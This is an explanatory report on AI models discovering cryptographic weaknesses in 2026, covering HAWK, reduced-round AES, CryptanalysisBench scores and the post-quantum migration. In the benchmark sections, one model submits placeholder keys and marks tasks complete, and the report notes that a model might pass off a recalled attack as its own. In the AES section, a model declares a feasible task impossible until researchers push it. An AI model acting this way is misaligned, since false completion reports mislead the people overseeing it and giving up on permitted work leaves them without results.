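# AI-Discovered Weaknesses in Cryptography and What They Mean for Defenders

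## How the strength of a cryptographic algorithm is judged

Cryptography supplies the mathematical methods that keep data secret and show who sent it. Cryptanalysis is the study of those methods to find weaknesses. People used to do nearly all of this work, with computers helping with the calculations. In 2026, reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, began to do it too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two cases from July: a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a future US signature standard, and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. In December, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography already in use.

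Nobody had to change any software after the July results. In December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up replacing older algorithms. An attack's consequences depend on how much work it takes and what it works against, and cryptographers can state both fairly exactly.

### What a web connection relies on

An ordinary visit to a secure website uses three kinds of algorithm. The browser and the server start with a key exchange, in which each sends the other a value over the open network and both arrive at the same secret key. An eavesdropper who sees the two values cannot work out the key. The server also sends a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. The browser checks the signature to confirm that it has reached the real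 site. A symmetric cipher then uses the shared key to both encrypt and decrypt the pages and passwords.

Key exchange and signatures use public-key cryptography, which needs a mathematical operation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, the oldest widely used public-key algorithm, relies on multiplication. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Bellovin (2026) points out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* that mathematicians have studied this problem, called factoring, for about 350 years. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a later and more efficient family of algorithms, relies on a different problem involving points on a curve.

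Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Confidence that they are comes from the number of capable people who have tried to solve them and failed. The McEliece encryption scheme, for example, has been studied since 1978. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, trace the main line of attack on it back to 1962 and find that most of the significant progress came more than 30 years ago. They work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, and they still trust the scheme. But they write that, because of recent advances on a second line of attack, its long history is a somewhat weaker argument for its security than it used to be.

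A record of failed attacks is strong evidence only if experts have tried hard to break the cipher. An obscure cipher that no expert has examined also has no known breaks. Anthropic expects to find weaknesses in ciphers that protect real systems but have had little scrutiny.

### The security level

Cryptographers express an algorithm's strength as a security level, measured in bits. NIST defines an algorithm as having S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. The best attack on a sound symmetric cipher is to try every key, so a 128-bit key gives about 128 bits of security. Public-key algorithms usually need longer keys for the same level because their mathematical structure allows attacks faster than trying every key. The security level is based on the best known attack, so the discovery of a faster one can lower it even if the algorithm hasn't changed.

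Each bit doubles the work, which makes changes in the security level easy to misread. Anthropic reported that recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version of HAWK, takes about 2^38 operations, where the earlier estimate was 2^64. Going from 64 to 38 looks like a cut of two fifths. The actual saving is

2^64 ÷ 2^38 = 2^(64−38) = 2^26 = 67,108,864,

so the new attack needs about one 67-millionth of the work. A processor core that performed a billion of these operations each second would need about 585 years for the old attack and less than five minutes for the new one. (Real operations in such attacks are slower than that, but the ratio stays the same.)

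No one could build a machine fast enough to try every key at the top of the range. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, imagines ten billion processor cores that each test ten billion keys a second. Together they would test 2^80 keys in under three and a half hours, but they would need about 400 years for 2^100 keys and about 108 billion years for 2^128.

Counting operations is still a crude measure, because it treats a lookup in an enormous memory as equal to an addition. Aumasson gives the example of an attack on a 128-bit key that takes 2^100 steps and 2^99 units of memory. By operation count, this beats trying all 2^128 keys. But an attacker with the resources for that much memory could use a tiny part of them to run 2^28 processors, about 268 million, and try every key in the time of 2^100 steps, so the attack has no advantage. NIST allows for this in its newer competitions by asking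 for a comparison instead of an operation count. Breaking a candidate in the top category must take at least as many resources as searching through every key of AES with 256-bit keys, under every measure of resources that NIST considers relevant.

### Reduced rounds and chosen plaintexts

AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, putting each block through the same scrambling step repeatedly. Each repetition is called a round, and AES with a 128-bit key has ten. When cryptanalysts cannot make progress against all ten, they attack a version with fewer rounds, called a reduced-round cipher. The July attack on AES, for example, covers seven rounds.

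According to Schneier's 2000 student guide, *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, most breaks start on reduced-round versions of a cipher and reach the full cipher later, sometimes years later. A cipher's security margin is the gap between the number of rounds that attacks have reached and the number its designers specified. When an analysis reached all 18 rounds of Keccak, the design that became the SHA-3 standard, Keccak's designers increased the number to 24, although the analysis did not produce a usable attack.

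Aumasson thinks such margins are too generous and would run AES-128 with nine rounds. The best attack on six rounds took 2^72 operations in 1998 and 2^44 in 2000. In his reading, the next two decades of work brought only modest gains, and attacks on modern symmetric ciphers tend to level off. He may well be right, but he is extrapolating from what human researchers achieved, which is little guide to what happens when the amount of effort changes.

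Many attacks on ciphers also assume a very obliging victim. In a chosen-plaintext attack the attacker can pick any input, have the victim encrypt it under the secret key, and see the result, as often as the attack requires. Cryptanalysts grant all this because a cipher that holds up under such conditions will hold up against an attacker with less access. The assumption can become absurd, however. The seven-round AES attack needs 2^105 chosen blocks. A block is 16 bytes, or 2^4, so the victim would have to encrypt

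2^105 × 2^4 = 2^109 bytes,

all under one key. A victim that encrypted a terabyte every second would finish in some 20 trillion years.

### A scale of severity

The table sorts attacks by whether anyone could carry them out and by what they would then reach.

| Kind of attack | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than earlier attacks, but infeasible | Seven-round AES, with 2^105 chosen blocks | Researchers adjust their estimate of the margin; users do nothing |
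| Feasible, on a weakened version | 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices: Anthropic's attack recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer | Cryptanalysts try to extend it to more rounds |
| Feasible, on a candidate | SIKE, a key-exchange candidate, in 2022 | The designers repair the candidate or withdraw it |
| Feasible, on a deployed system | MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files: the makers of the Flame spyware used its weakness to pass their code off as Microsoft's | Users must replace the algorithm, and some damage may already be past repair |

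Real cases do not always fit one row. The HAWK attack is feasible against the smallest version but not against the larger ones. A deployed algorithm can also lose strength without becoming breakable. When researchers lowered their estimate of the strength of the elliptic curve BN256 from 128 bits to around 100, the internet company Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency project Zcash both moved to a stronger curve, although they acknowledged that there was no practical risk. Aumasson, who recounts the episode, adds that Zcash's replacement also turned out to have less than 128 bits of strength.

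Aumasson would call an algorithm in BN256's position "wounded" and reserve "broken" for algorithms that someone could attack now or soon, with around 2^80 operations. Most cryptographers use "broken" much earlier. In the academic sense that Schneier sets out, a cipher is broken as soon as anyone finds an attack that takes less work than trying every key. An attack on a 128-bit key that takes 2^110 operations would qualify, though Aumasson's imaginary machine would need about 400,000 years to run it. Schneier calls such a result a "certificational weakness", meaning that the cipher does not perform as advertised. The difference between the two meanings of "broken" causes trouble whenever cryptographers' news reaches the public, and Schneier (2026) had to explain it to readers again during the December announcements, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

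There are decent reasons to raise the alarm before an attack is practical. An attack that takes less work than the designers claimed shows that they misunderstood something about their own algorithm, and that may lead to stronger attacks. Replacing an algorithm also takes years, so it is too late to start warning people once a working attack exists. Aumasson objects that the difference between 2^200 and 2^256 operations doesn't affect anyone's safety, since both are impossible, and that exploiting a bug in the victim's software is a far easier way to get the keys than even a 2^90 attack. This argument is strong for symmetric ciphers, where attacks have improved slowly, but public-key algorithms have a less reassuring history, as SIKE will show.

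### Flaws in the mathematics and flaws in the program

The bugs Aumasson has in mind are implementation flaws, which are mistakes a programmer makes in turning a sound algorithm into code. Anthropic's model had already found such flaws in several widely used cryptographic libraries before the July results. They can be very serious, but the remedy is familiar. The library's maintainers correct the code and users install the update, while people who use a different library don't need to change anything.

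A mathematical weakness lies in the algorithm itself, so every correct implementation shares it. No maintainer can fix it alone, because the code already does what the standard requires. A browser that drops a weak key exchange, for example, can no longer connect to servers that don't offer a replacement. The problem is worse for signatures. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that authentication becomes secure only when a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key, since an attacker needs to forge just one. Some organisations have prepared by building systems that let them replace one algorithm with another, a property called crypto-agility, but many have not.

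### Public competitions and the fall of SIKE

Because a mathematical weakness is so damaging after an algorithm is adopted, standards bodies try to have weaknesses found beforehand. NIST does this through open competitions in which designers publish complete specifications, along with the attacks they know of and the estimated computing resources each requires. Anyone may attack the candidates, and NIST promises in *Round 3 Additional Signatures* to post all relevant comments in full.

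NIST's competition for algorithms that resist quantum computers began in December 2016, with submissions due in November 2017. After three rounds of elimination, NIST announced its first choices in July 2022. It published standards for three of them in August 2024, including ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. NIST is still running a separate contest for additional signature schemes. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (NIST, 2026) lists HAWK among the candidates that advanced in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation.

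ML-KEM relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In July 2022 NIST also moved four key-exchange candidates based on different problems into a fourth round. Alagic and colleagues explain that NIST wanted to reduce the risk that a single breakthrough would leave no usable standard. One of the four was SIKE, whose designers included people from Amazon, Microsoft and several universities. It hid its secret in an isogeny, a kind of map between two elliptic curves. The underlying scheme, SIDH, dated from 2011. Castryck and Decru (2023) report in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that earlier general attacks on the scheme all took exponential time, meaning that the work multiplied with every fixed increase in key size.

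SIKE entered the fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July a member of NIST's public mailing list shared a paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, in Belgium, that described an attack on SIKE, and passed on their timings (Doge Protocol, 2022, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*). On a single processor core, the attack recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed version in about 62 minutes. The largest version took 20 hours and 37 minutes, roughly 20 times as long. By NIST's categories, the largest version should have been about 2^128 times harder to break than the smallest, so larger keys would not have fixed the weakness. For HAWK, by contrast, doubling the key size would restore the security level it lost. In the published version of their paper, Castryck and Decru reduced the time for SIKE's smallest version to about ten minutes.

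SIKE's public keys included the positions of certain points after the secret map had moved them, and the attack exploited this extra information. Its main tool was a theorem in pure mathematics published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH appeared. David Jao, one of the scheme's inventors, replied on the list within 15 minutes and called the result "legitimate, and very impressive". Jao mentioned a possible repair but warned that attacks only ever get better. Eleven days later, another cryptographer on the list pointed to a two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired version too.

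Dustin Moody of NIST said in Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody* that his team had seen no weaknesses in SIKE before the paper. That is fair for SIKE itself, though Castryck and Decru list an earlier attack on variants of SIDH with unbalanced parameters. The episode can be counted as a success for open review, since SIKE never became a standard. It also shows how late a break can come, since the scheme had been public for 11 years and experts had looked for a break through three rounds of a competition. By then, at least one messaging service already used SIDH. In *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)" affects xx messenger*, xx network told users that their messages remained safe only because the service combined SIDH with a conventional key exchange, an arrangement known as a hybrid.

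The attack affected only SIKE and its close relatives, because other isogeny schemes do not publish the extra points it used. One of those schemes, SQIsign, is among the nine signature candidates still in NIST's current contest.

### Post-quantum cryptography and stored traffic

NIST began this work because of the threat from quantum computers, which is unrelated to AI. A quantum computer calculates with the states of quantum systems and would solve a few problems far faster than an ordinary computer. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, would let a quantum computer solve the factoring problem behind RSA and the problem behind elliptic curves. Nobody has yet built one large enough to run the algorithm against real keys, and predictions vary widely about when someone will. Post-quantum cryptography consists of public-key algorithms, such as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that run on today's computers and rely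 on problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum method.

Schneier was surprised to see the NSA recommend post-quantum algorithms in response to discoveries by AI, since they are fairly new and cryptanalysts have studied them much less than the algorithms they replace. With fewer failed attacks as evidence of their strength, they ought to be the riskier choice. This objection is reasonable, but the older algorithms' record of withstanding attacks is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most web connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum algorithms, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

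Waiting for certainty is risky because encrypted data can outlast the algorithm that protects it. An eavesdropper who cannot read a connection today can record it, including the key exchange, and keep the recording until a better attack or a quantum computer arrives. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA states that adversaries are already doing it. A new algorithm protects only what people send after they adopt it. The signatures that authenticate websites don't carry the same risk, because the browser checks them when it connects, and someone who learns to forge one in ten years cannot impersonate the site today. Valsorda therefore recommends replacing key exchange first, though he now considers signatures urgent as well.

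How much this matters depends on how long a secret has to be kept. Bellovin observes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while hardly anyone will care by then about an old list of Amazon purchases. Estimates of how long encrypted data would stay secret used to depend on guesses about when a large quantum computer would exist. But attackers don't need a quantum computer if an ordinary one can exploit a mathematical weakness, and Valsorda warns that recordings of connections made with 256-bit curves may become readable much sooner than their owners planned.

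## How reasoning models became able to do cryptanalysis

General-purpose language models found the 2026 weaknesses, but early in 2025 researchers were still testing such models on puzzles. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested models on nine ciphers and encodings, from Morse code and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, to RSA and AES. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) found significant gaps in what the models of that spring could decrypt, even with classical ciphers.

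In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that language models had gone "in just one year" from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. This slightly overstates how weak earlier models were, since models like GPT-4 could already solve 77% of a set of simple ciphers in 2023. But models did go on to find such flaws, and they improved very quickly.

### Two meanings of "AI cryptanalysis"

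In his August 2026 talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, distinguishes two activities that often go by the same name. In the older one, researchers train a neural network directly on samples of a cipher's inputs, outputs and keys, then use it to recover a key or to tell the cipher's output from random data. Aron Gohr did this in 2019 with Speck, a small block cipher. In 2022 a project called SALSA applied the approach to learning with errors, a lattice problem related to the one behind ML-KEM. Both led to much further research. But such a network learns only from samples of one cipher, so researchers have to train a new one for each cipher.

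In the newer kind of work, a language model reads an algorithm's specification and source code, compares the design with attacks it knows, proposes a new attack and writes programs to test it. People can read and check the attack, and the same model can work on a different cipher the next day. All the 2026 findings with published methods came from this kind of work.

### CryptanalysisBench

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public measurements. It is a set of 191 tasks released on 20 July, eight days before Anthropic announced its HAWK and AES results. Its eight authors work at ETH Zurich, Anthropic, the University of Haifa, Technische Universität Berlin and Tel Aviv University. Most of the targets are losing candidates from four NIST competitions, so nobody planted their weaknesses. This was a change from earlier tests such as *AICrypto*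 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which drew on hacking contests, where the organisers hide a flaw for competitors to find.

Tier 1 has 49 algorithms with known practical attacks. Tier 2 has 142 for which the authors generally knew of none, each at full strength and in three weakened versions. An agent gets the source code and has two hours to write an attack program. A sealed-off program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The benchmark then runs the attack against fresh secrets to check whether it works.

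Some tasks only ask the attacker to tell two cases apart, which a coin toss gets right half the time. For these the attack must succeed in at least 17 of 20 trials. The chance of doing that by guessing is

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2^20 = 1,351 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.13%,

where the four numbers count the ways to win exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 trials. Each model had two runs at every task and needed to succeed in only one.

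| Model | Tier 1 algorithms broken, of 49 | Tier 2 algorithms broken in any version, of 142 | Tier 2 success rate at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |

Between them, the models broke 14 Tier 2 algorithms at full strength (last column), but only two of those breaks exploited a flaw in the design. Ten exploited bugs in the sample code, and two exploited gaps in the written specification. One design flaw was in SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating data on small devices. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same attack, which recovers the full 128-bit key after two queries. Previously published attacks worked only on weakened or smaller versions of SpoC. The other design flaw was in KINDI, a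 key-exchange candidate whose designers had left out a standard safeguard and supplied a proof that the scheme didn't need it. Mythos 5 broke the scheme, and the attack exposed an error in the proof.

The Tier 1 scores have a different problem because the attacks are public and the models may remember them. The models were not allowed to look attacks up, but they could still recall them. While working on two of the tasks, Mythos 5 wrote that it "shouldn't recall the known attack but should analyze the code". A model that follows this instruction could present a remembered attack as newly derived, and the researchers say they cannot fully tell the two apart.

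Their best check is AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. An efficient attack on its core appeared in a paper in May 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. The attack works when the same secret is used with several different public settings, and it gets harder with fewer settings. The published attack needed only 11 settings and about 33 hours of computing. Two models succeeded with 25 settings, using a shortcut that isn't in the paper, but none succeeded with 15 or rediscovered the paper's main method. So the models can reason about an unfamiliar scheme, but here they fell well short of the best human work.

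The benchmark also cannot score an attack that needs too much computation to run, such as the one on seven-round AES. When every model fails on a Tier 2 algorithm, the algorithm may simply be sound.

These scores are already out of date. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work. The main cyber results for later models concern flaws in software. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 names four such tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on one of them, ExploitBench, but neither gives a figure for cryptanalysis. OpenAI and Anthropic say the discoveries announced in December came from tests of unreleased models. Those discoveries go far beyond anything in the July scores.

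### The abilities involved

Cryptanalysts need to know many earlier attacks, because new ones usually build on them. According to Saarinen, the models have trained on all of the field's main preprint archive. Opus 4.8 rebuilt a published 2019 attack on one candidate in about 100 minutes. But other abilities seem to have improved more than knowledge of the literature. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the weakest models tested, repeatedly named the right attack and then failed to carry it out. Giving an agent the relevant paper helped in some cases but not others. In one case it made things worse, because the agent pursued the paper's computationally heavy attack and missed a lighter one that it had found without the paper.

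The models have improved most clearly at carrying out attacks. Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 Tier 1 algorithms, Sonnet 4.6 broke 34 and Sonnet 5 broke 37. The small model Haiku 4.5 broke none, and often submitted something like a key of all zeros and marked the task complete. Mythos 5 led mainly because it wrote better programs, since the other models had spotted largely the same weaknesses.

Most of the evidence that models can do long mathematical reasoning comes from outside cryptography. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Attacks on public-key algorithms are largely mathematics, so gains like these should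 carry over to them, though neither result measures that directly.

Long searches also need persistence. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, its Tier 1 total rose from 42 to 47. One of the additions was SIKE, which it broke after 8.9 hours using Castryck and Decru's published attack. In Anthropic's HAWK project, several agents worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One of them gave up on the key idea too early, and another made it work. The HAWK result is weaker evidence of improvement because it comes from a successful project with a single model.

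### Saarinen's experiments

Saarinen thinks the leap in models' ability "happened suddenly" and that the best models are now very good, but that nobody can reliably get advanced results from a single prompt. In his account, the researcher directs the work, asks for code and tests at each step, and has models from different companies check each other's output.

One of Saarinen's own projects is an example. In June 2026 four researchers argued that an attacker could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the key size. Their argument relied on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen built much of the attack with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in two days, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. One step had to succeed reasonably often, but it succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice the size. The 51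 trials are weak evidence on their own, because even the earlier success rate would predict less than one success. The stronger evidence was that a quantity governing how many attempts the attack needs grew about 360-fold when the size doubled. Saarinen concluded that one of the assumptions was false and that the attack does not run in polynomial time.

Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, accepted that the assumption was invalid. After Anthropic published its own attack on HAWK, Ling wrote on NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis".

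Saarinen's AI experiments also produced a new attack on certain codes of the kind used in McEliece encryption. It solved five challenges from a prize contest that closed in 2024. One of them, labelled 252, took about six minutes on a laptop, while the highest-labelled challenge anyone had solved by the deadline was 83. The labels are based on the work a very naive attack would need, so they overstate the achievement, and the new method is effective only for particular parameters. Saarinen does not present it as a break of Classic McEliece, the version that standards bodies have considered.

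Saarinen sent hundreds of prompts in two days, whereas a researcher on Anthropic's AES project sent three substantive prompts in three days. Saarinen complains that the companies make research sound as if it takes one instruction. Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview and a budget of roughly $100,000 may explain part of the difference. But Anthropic also chose which projects to write about, so Saarinen's experience is probably the better guide to what a cryptographer with ordinary access could expect that summer.

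### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the central conjectures about which problems are hard. The hypothesis, from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each on three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this limit, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

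Leaving aside a much smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power of a constant times

n × (log log n ÷ √log n).

The fraction in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for every c. But it shrinks so slowly that for a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, it is still about 4.3 ÷ 4.5, or 0.97. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the paper's own settings, the algorithm just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer will ever hold an input large enough to benefit.

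The refutation did not reduce the security of any deployed algorithm. An attacker can rewrite the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but that puzzle is far below Szeider's threshold, and the new algorithm would search it exhaustively. Even if true, the hypothesis could not have guaranteed the security of AES, because it was about the hardest puzzles as they grow without limit, while a cipher needs ordinary keys of one fixed size to be hard to find. The refutation does mean that many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard" no longer give a reason to think the other problem is hard. Those problems may still be hard, but showing it will take new arguments.

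It is more worrying as a precedent. The hypothesis stood for 27 years, and people trusted it partly because years of attempts to refute it had failed, which is also part of the reason they trust factoring and elliptic curves. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier that gives this reason for believing several hardness conjectures and comments that it is "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

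Later AI-assisted papers bring similar mathematics closer to cryptography, and readers can easily mistake them for breaks. Smart (2026) applies the October method to lattice problems under stated conditions in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, but explicitly disclaims a practical attack. Anthropic has also published quantum algorithms for module lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Ryan (2026) states in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

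### What drives the gains

The obvious explanation for the progress is that the models reason better in general, which helps with cryptanalysis as well as mathematics and programming. But developers may just be using more computing power on each problem, the tools may have improved, or the weaknesses may have been ones that anyone who looked could have found.

More computing time helps. Mythos 5 broke 61 Tier 2 algorithms in two hours and 75 when given eight times as long. But in most of the newly solved tasks, it had already found the weakness in the two-hour run and had run out of time to exploit it. Nearly all the extra breaks at full strength exploited bugs in the sample code. Switching models made a bigger difference, since Opus 4.8 broke only 37 algorithms in two hours, compared with 61 for Mythos 5. That comparison is imperfect because two models can do very different amounts of calculation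 in the same time.

Every model in the benchmark worked in the same environment, so the tools available cannot explain the differences between them. In the AIMer tests, the models that succeeded wrote their own small solvers, while those that gave the same equations to a general mathematics package ran out of memory or time.

A more plausible explanation is that few had tried. A determined expert might have found a two-query attack on SpoC years ago, but there was little reason to keep looking after SpoC lost its competition. Anthropic's first runs on AES ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find, and useful ideas came only after a researcher told the same model that it was giving up too soon. But a lack of attempts cannot explain why Sonnet 4.5 failed on 40 of the 49 Tier 1 algorithms when it was asked to try.

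Better models therefore account for most of the measured progress, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate the reasons they got better. Saarinen lists several causes, including training on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, enormous spending on computing, and training data that covers nearly all published cryptography. A model could improve at cryptanalysis because it reasons better or because it was trained on more cryptography. To find out which, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without the cryptographic material.

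## The July 2026 attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES. Both came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. They are the best-documented cases of AI cryptanalysis because Anthropic released a technical paper and code for each. For AES, it also released a record of the model's reasoning from the session where the model had the main idea.

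### Two targets with different histories

HAWK's designers first published it in December 2022. It signs and checks messages quickly, its signatures are only 555 bytes, and it needs only whole-number arithmetic. According to Saarinen, many saw it as a successor to Falcon, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST is already standardising. HAWK starts with a very regular lattice and disguises it with a secret transformation. Its security depends on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices are the same shape viewed in different ways (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026).

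HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years, but NIST still asked for more analysis of this problem in the number system HAWK uses when it advanced the scheme in May 2026. Straznickas and Weis (2026) quote NIST's remark that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" in that number system in their paper on the new attack, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*.

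Other researchers had been getting closer. In 2024 Luo and colleagues broke an assumption behind HAWK's original security argument, and the designers had to amend it. In *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that knowing a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would roughly halve the bits of work needed to recover a key, but they left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Earlier in 2026, before the June attempt that Saarinen showed to be flawed, Cong Ling's group had published a method that might have led to a faster attack.

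Researchers have been studying AES for much longer than HAWK. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, trace the line of attacks they built on back to 2008. In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir published the first attack in this line that was faster than trying every key on seven rounds of AES-128. It took 2^116 operations. Derbez, Fouque and Jean reduced this to 2^99 in 2013, and no one improved on their figure for 13 years. Against all ten rounds, the best attack is only about four times faster than trying every key.

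### How much the researchers contributed

One Anthropic researcher directed the HAWK project. Anthropic says this person has a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattice cryptography. Several agents worked together, mostly without help, in a closed environment with access to mathematical software and published papers. The researcher advised on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checks. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

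The AES project cost about the same and took the model about a week. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini ran it. Both have long records in security research, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a practitioner's walkthrough of the result, but Anthropic says they are not experts in cryptography. They built a system in which the model could propose hypotheses and run experiments to test them, and asked it to improve on the best attacks on AES. At first the model would not engage with the problem and claimed that improvement was impossible. Its early runs ended with messages that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and that a different outcome would need a different target.

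A researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The model then rewrote its agents' instructions to look for new ideas, and it began to find some for six rounds. The researcher then asked why it wasn't working on seven. Three more messages had arrived by the next night: an instruction to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, a refusal to let the model switch to a different cipher, and a reminder that easy findings were not the aim. None of the messages contained any mathematics. The model came up with its main idea after about three days and needed a few more to refine the attack. By then it had written about a billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce.

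Anthropic says that the model discovered the attack "fully autonomously". That fairly describes the mathematics, since Nasr and Carlini credit the model with the main idea, the optimisations and the arguments for correctness. But people chose AES and seven rounds, and kept the model from moving to another cipher. Anthropic's count of three substantive prompts also leaves out the two earlier messages. Those two probably mattered most, because before them the model was not looking for new ideas or concentrating on seven rounds.

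### What the first refusal shows

The model that called the task impossible completed it within about a week of being pushed, so its refusal was poor evidence of its ability. It seems to have repeated cryptographers' general opinion of AES, which is reasonable but no substitute for a serious search. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs, or who gave Mythos Preview two unattended hours (the standard limit in CryptanalysisBench), would have concluded that it could not improve on the published attacks. A model that fails under particular conditions may still be capable of a good deal more. In the HAWK project, too, one agent dismissed as infeasible the idea that another turned into the attack.

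After the researcher's first message, the model tried harder and also reorganised how its agents searched. Both changes may have helped, and we can't separate their effects using the published account. The model's claim that there was nothing easy to find was also reasonable, since the improvement took a billion tokens and was modest. This case doesn't show that urging always works, because Anthropic gives no count of the times when similar urging led nowhere. For many ciphers, a model may still be right to say it can't improve on the existing result.

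### The HAWK result

The model found a symmetry of the kind van Gent and Pulles had described, a way of mapping HAWK's lattice onto itself that earlier attacks had not used. An attacker can use this symmetry to recover the key by solving much smaller lattice problems than the designers had assumed would be necessary.

HAWK comes in three sizes. Its designers proposed the two larger ones for real use and supplied the smallest, HAWK-256, as a practice target for cryptanalysts. The table gives the estimated work needed to recover a key. The figures for the larger sizes are in logic gates, the basic steps of a computer circuit, so they aren't directly comparable with those for HAWK-256.

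| Version | Earlier estimate | With the new attack | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

The attack reduces HAWK's estimated key strength in bits by 41% for HAWK-256, 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. These reductions are smaller than the halving Anthropic describes, but the size of the lattice problem comes closer to halving. For HAWK-512, the designers had assumed that an attacker must find short vectors in 452 dimensions, and Straznickas and Weis reduce this to 257. For HAWK-1024, the number falls from 940 to 513.

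The larger versions are still impractical to attack. Aumasson's hypothetical machine, with ten billion processor cores, would take about 100,000 years to perform 2^108 operations.

Anyone who can rent a large server could break HAWK-256. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core machine. The attack produces an equivalent key rather than the victim's original secret. Anthropic's code signs a message with this key and confirms that HAWK's reference software accepts the signature.

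### HAWK's withdrawal

HAWK's designers withdrew it as a candidate on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement and 11 weeks after NIST had advanced it to the third round. Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. A NIST page last updated on 13 October lists HAWK as withdrawn by its submission team.

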